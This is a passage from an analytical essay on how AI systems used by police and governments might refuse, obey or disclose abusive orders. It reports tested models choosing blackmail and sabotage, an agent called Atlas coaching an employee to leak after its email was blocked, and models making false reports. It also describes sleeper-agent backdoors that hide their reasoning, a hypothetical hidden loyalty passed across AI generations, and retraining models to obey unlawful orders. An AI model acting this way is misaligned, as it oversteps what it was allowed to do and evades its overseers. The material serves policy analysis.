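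Even an accurate rate would not fit Grimes's formula well. If an AI system disclosed information in 5% of the cases of serious abuse it encountered, the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 independent cases would be over 99%. A police force processes that many cases in a day, so it would be unlikely to keep its secrets for a week.

But the force could discover the problem first by giving the system thousands of invented orders before trusting it with a real one, which it can't do with recruits. If the system ever contacted an outsider, engineers could change its instructions, block its email or buy another model. Because all copies of a model share the same training, the change would work for every copy at once. Among 1,000 clerks, by contrast, one with an unusual conscience may go unnoticed for years.

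### Whether trained values carry over

A developer might try to train a model to refuse unlawful orders wherever someone uses it. Training can't cover every situation, so success depends on whether the model also refuses such orders in new ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models by giving them a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. After training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined such options in very similar situations, it still did so 15% of the time. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

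A much smaller set of training examples worked equally well, though they did not resemble the tests. In these examples, people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on situations like the tests had not improved audit results, so a developer who relied on the tests alone would have thought the model trained that way was safer than it was.

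In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These results are encouraging, but the tests measured the model's own misconduct, not whether it would refuse to carry out someone else's.

In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and an agency would probably give its system its own name and role. According to that work, nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had also consisted of chats without tools, which proved insufficient when the models acted as agents. A model might therefore decline to discuss how to draw up a list of dissidents but produce the list when given a database and a routine task.

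In December 2026 Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' best methods may be exceptions, or they may generalize only to situations that Anthropic has thought to test.

Poor generalisation might also cause trouble for a repressive state. If it trained a model to obey orders in ordinary police work, the model might still refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But the state would find this out by testing, and could then train the model to obey that order too.

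### Whether AI systems should report at all

*AIs as Whistleblowers*, a post on Substack, argues for deliberately training AI systems to report misconduct. It focuses on systems that companies use internally, which can read files, staff messages and the logs of people and other AI systems. These systems already sometimes report misconduct, though no one intended them to. The post argues that developers could probably train them to investigate further and to match their claims to the evidence.

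The case seems stronger for a highly automated enforcement agency. An AI system might be the only one to see both a list of targets and the reasons for choosing them. It has no salary or family for the agency to threaten, so the personal risk of reporting, which deters many people in the volunteer's dilemma, hardly applies.

Anthropic accepts that AI systems could in principle prevent some large-scale harms by reporting wrongdoing, but considers such reports generally inappropriate for current systems. A model often has only part of the relevant information and may misunderstand the situation. In the Petri tests, some models tried to report companies for putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the ocean. If AI systems handled a billion tasks a day and made a false accusation in one in a million, they would accuse 1,000 innocent people or organisations every day. Even a correct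 report can expose private information about people who did nothing wrong, and an enforcement agency's files contain a lot of such information.

Aengus Lynch, who led the 2026 tests, called Atlas's behaviour "an example of AI out of control" even if its motives were ethical. He asked The Bureau of Investigative Journalism who was accountable, since nobody had told the system to leak or to coach an employee. He thought it hard to hold Jenny fully responsible because much of what persuaded her had come from Atlas. A court could presumably still punish her.

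AI reporting also wouldn't necessarily protect people from the state. In the American tests, the models wrote to regulators who might have stopped a fraud. In a country where protest is a crime, a model that behaved the same way might report protesters to the police. To prevent this, its developer would have to decide which laws deserve enforcement and which authorities deserve trust. A government that ran its own copy of the model could make those decisions itself.

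Refusing openly is less risky than reporting. It requires no outside contact, and a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a false accusation. Lynch and colleagues favour it when a model believes its user is committing fraud, as do OpenAI and Anthropic in the published rules for their models. But a clerk who refuses an order may later tell a journalist about it, whereas an official refused by an AI system can try another model, and nobody else will know unless a colleague sees the attempt or someone keeps a record of it.

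## AI systems in government use: refusal, obedience and disclosure

If an AI system refuses an official's order, the official may be able to try another system. That depends on the rules developers set for their models, the contracts they sign with governments, and whether the government can run a model itself.

### What developers want their models to refuse

Anthropic has published a document on how Claude should behave, which it calls a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage from it saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law. The passage addresses the fear that machines will obey orders that some soldiers and clerks would refuse. But Anthropic considers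 it generally inappropriate for current models to report to outsiders, so Claude might refuse an order as some clerks would, but it would not be expected to tell a newspaper about it.

The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for aligning the model rather than a binding statement or a source of legal liability. If Claude helped put someone on a watch list, that person presumably couldn't sue Anthropic for violating the constitution.

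OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives root rules the most authority, followed by OpenAI's system rules, the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the user's requests. A police force that built its own tool on the model would be the developer, so its instructions would override its officers' requests but not OpenAI's rules. The root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against violating laws or causing direct physical harm, and no customer can switch them off. If two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing.

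OpenAI also lists red lines. Its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and it will not allow anyone to use them to erode participation in civic processes. These commitments appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality at a very broad level.

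A model could easily recognise a request to rank a city's residents by political loyalty. It would have more trouble with a thousand separate requests, each to summarise a different resident's posts, because each request looks like ordinary office work.

An earlier version of the Model Spec told models not to promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. The February 2025 version told them not to actively do things that violate the law, according to the blogger Zvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The difference could matter in an enforcement agency, because a model that drafts a justification for an unlawful arrest facilitates the arrest but does not carry it out. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, which is consistent with GPT-5.5's poor record in the fraud tests.

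Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026, meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It applies to the company's in-house models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The trade publication THE Journal reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

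Under such a code, Atlas would probably be at fault for coaching a junior researcher after the system blocked its email. Rules about human control protect people better from an AI system that acts on its own than from abuse that the human in control wants.

### Systems that follow the law

Developers could avoid some moral judgements by training AI systems to obey the law, whoever gives the orders. Forethought recommends that developers include this rule in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in their contracts with governments. It expects pressure for lawful behaviour to be especially strong in government and the armed forces, where AI systems will face a lot of scrutiny.

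It also describes how leaders could weaken the rule. In one scenario, a popular president demands AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. In another, an army hurries to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which should prevail if they conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. In both scenarios, the important decision comes when the government buys the system, long before anyone gives an unlawful order.

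A law-following system might have helped in the Robodebt case. One official recognised that existing legislation did not support the scheme. Software that reached the same conclusion could have declined to issue the debts without risking a career. But it would have needed to interpret welfare law better than the senior officials who went ahead, or to act on its own reading rather than theirs. If they had given it a memo stating that the scheme was lawful, it might well have complied.

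The law also permits a great deal of surveillance. *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, a post on the blog Programmable Mutter, explains that an executive order forbids the NSA from deliberately watching US citizens, but no strong legal controls stop the military from buying data that companies gathered for advertising. Language models make such purchases more useful because they can combine many sources into a coherent picture of one person. A system that only followed the law would have little reason to object, and even less in a country whose government writes the laws to suit itself.

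The post argues that the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was really about this kind of office work, not an army of robots.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on classified US government networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, according to Vincent (2026) in the defence news outlet DefenseScoop. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion.

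On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about the part its technology had played in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

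Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave most of the official reasons. He cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, and the question about the operation abroad, which raised concern that the company might disable its software. A military has good reason to worry about this, since it cannot easily plan an operation around a tool the supplier might withdraw.

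Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), in September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October and was introducing models tuned for military use.

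The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

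Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote switch to turn Claude off. The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

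Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They called the security grounds a pretext and said the department had not explained how it could lawfully carry out mass domestic surveillance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive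 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

### How far a company can act as a check

In this dispute the company, rather than the model, refused, and its refusal led to disclosure. A clerk who declines an order may be the only witness to it, but a company with lawyers can sue the government, and anyone can then read in the court's opinion what the government demanded and when. The public learned without a leak which limits the Pentagon wanted removed, but not whether the Pentagon had ever used Claude, or planned to use it, for mass surveillance of Americans.

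Companies are easier to replace than a whole staff, though. If an order passes through five people who could each stop it, the agency needs all five to comply, but it needs only one of five suppliers offering similar models. If each supplier had a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse about 3% of the time. Even at 90% each, all five would refuse only 59% of the time. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because the other suppliers can see what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

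For the same reason, Forethought's recommendation that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers could have a drawback. The recommendation is meant to prevent any single company from using those systems to seize power, but a government with several providers can also ignore a refusal from any one of them.

A provider also has to know what its customer is doing before it can intervene. Microsoft restricted the services it provided to Unit 8200 only after journalists reported what the unit kept on Microsoft's servers.

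### Records held by AI companies

When an official uses a model on an AI company's own servers, each request leaves the agency. The company may keep provider logs, which record what customers ask its hosted models to do. If its staff find that a police force has been asking for help tracking dissidents abroad, they can close the account and publish what they found. No one inside the police force has to leak anything, and the force can do little to punish staff at a company in another country.

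Such a record can be very informative, because an official has to describe the task to get a useful answer. That description often includes who the targets are and what the agency wants to know about them, which the official might never put in a memo.

Automation should make exposure through provider logs more likely, because software makes many more requests than people do. Suppose a company reviews one request in 1,000, chosen at random. An office that sends 100 requests has about a 10% chance of having at least one reviewed. For an automated system that sends 10,000, the chance is over 99.9%. A real company would probably search for suspicious requests instead, which would improve its chances if the search worked well but would miss some requests if officials learned to disguise them.

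Companies may also monitor customers' use of their AI less closely than they could. OpenAI lists people's privacy in their conversations with AI among its red lines, and Microsoft does not open customers' files when it investigates misuse. These protections are sensible for ordinary customers, but they also benefit repressive agencies. A company may be especially reluctant to expose its own government, which can cancel contracts or, as Anthropic found, take harsher action. On a classified network, the provider may not be able to see the requests.

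Provider logs are most likely to expose officials who use a foreign company's public service, perhaps against their own agency's rules. A careful agency can avoid this by using a domestic provider or running the model itself.

### Mistakes by AI agents

An AI agent can also disclose information without anyone intending it. OpenAI distinguishes between models that misunderstand a task, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a website, and models that understand the task but make mistakes carrying it out. It tells its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

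A clerk who emails the wrong attachment may expose one file, but an AI agent that can search an agency's pooled records could put thousands of names into a report for the wrong department or save them where outsiders can open them. Such mistakes would be breaches rather than leaks. Like the exposure of the Shanghai police database, they might reveal more about the public than about the police.

An agency can reduce the risk of accidental disclosure by limiting what each AI agent can read and where it can send the results, but it would lose some of the convenience of pooling its records. Once the agency finds a mistake, it can correct every copy of the agent, so such accidents should be most common in a new system's first months.

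### Running a model without its developer

A state can avoid both provider logs and a supplier's objections by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The state gives up little in quality by doing so. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026.

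A three-month delay in getting a new model hardly matters for most enforcement work. Much of the platform in Xinjiang seems to have run on simple rules, and an agency doesn't need the newest model to summarise informants' reports or match names across databases. A delay might matter more in a coup or a cyberattack, where the other side could have a better model.

Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. If it refuses to rank residents by loyalty, engineers can train it on examples in which it complies. They may not need to, because some models already obey most unlawful instructions in tests. A closed model's developer can make similar changes for a customer it trusts. Military tuning of the kind the Pentagon is buying does not necessarily weaken refusals, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

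Rules such as Anthropic's constitution constrain a government only while it depends on the company that wrote them. Democratic governments that buy from domestic companies may stay dependent for years because they want the best model and the support that comes with it. The governments most likely to order mass repression have more reason to end that dependence.

However, an agency that runs a model independently needs people to maintain the computers, connect the model to the agency's records and train it to do what it used to refuse. An engineer who prepares thousands of examples of obedience to unlawful orders knows exactly what the agency wants, and the examples are a written record of it, much like the censorship training data on Baidu's server. The state therefore escapes the provider's scrutiny but gains a few insiders whose leaks could seriously damage it.

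### Hidden loyalties

Governments also have to worry that a model may serve someone else. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, distinguishes general ideological bias from backdoors and secret loyalties. A backdoor makes the model take some covert action when a particular condition appears, while a secret loyalty leads it to advance someone's interests whenever an opportunity arises.

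In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a surprisingly small number of tainted documents in the training data can create such a trigger.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty could suppress disclosure. If it analysed intelligence, it might overlook evidence against the person it favours, so officials who could have reported the abuse would never learn of it. A backdoor could increase disclosure if a foreign state used it to copy an agency's files. This is a particular risk for governments that download a foreign model to escape a provider's scrutiny.

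Very few people would need to know about a hidden loyalty in an AI system. If five engineers inserted one, Grimes's formula gives about a 1% chance of a leak in ten years, even at the higher of his two leak rates. In Forethought's scenario, there might be no engineers to leak. The head of an AI company who had replaced employees with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on to the next until one controlled military robots. This would require very capable AI and a company where nobody else examines what the systems are doing.

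Outside auditors might find a hidden loyalty, given enough access. In another experiment described by the Foundation for American Innovation, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Most outside auditors can also only ask questions. A government running an open-weight model has the weights but may never see the training data.

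In the United States, the bodies that could test government AI for such loyalties belong to the executive branch, so they have more reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power than for loyalty to the president. AI companies also depend on the executive for contracts and licences to export chips, so they may anticipate what it wants without being told. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress create an independent evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, that would report to Congress and publish its results where possible.

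Such a body would add people outside the executive who understand what the government's AI systems do and can lawfully report it. AI companies might welcome this, because if an official asked for a backdoor, a company could truthfully answer that the evaluators would find it.
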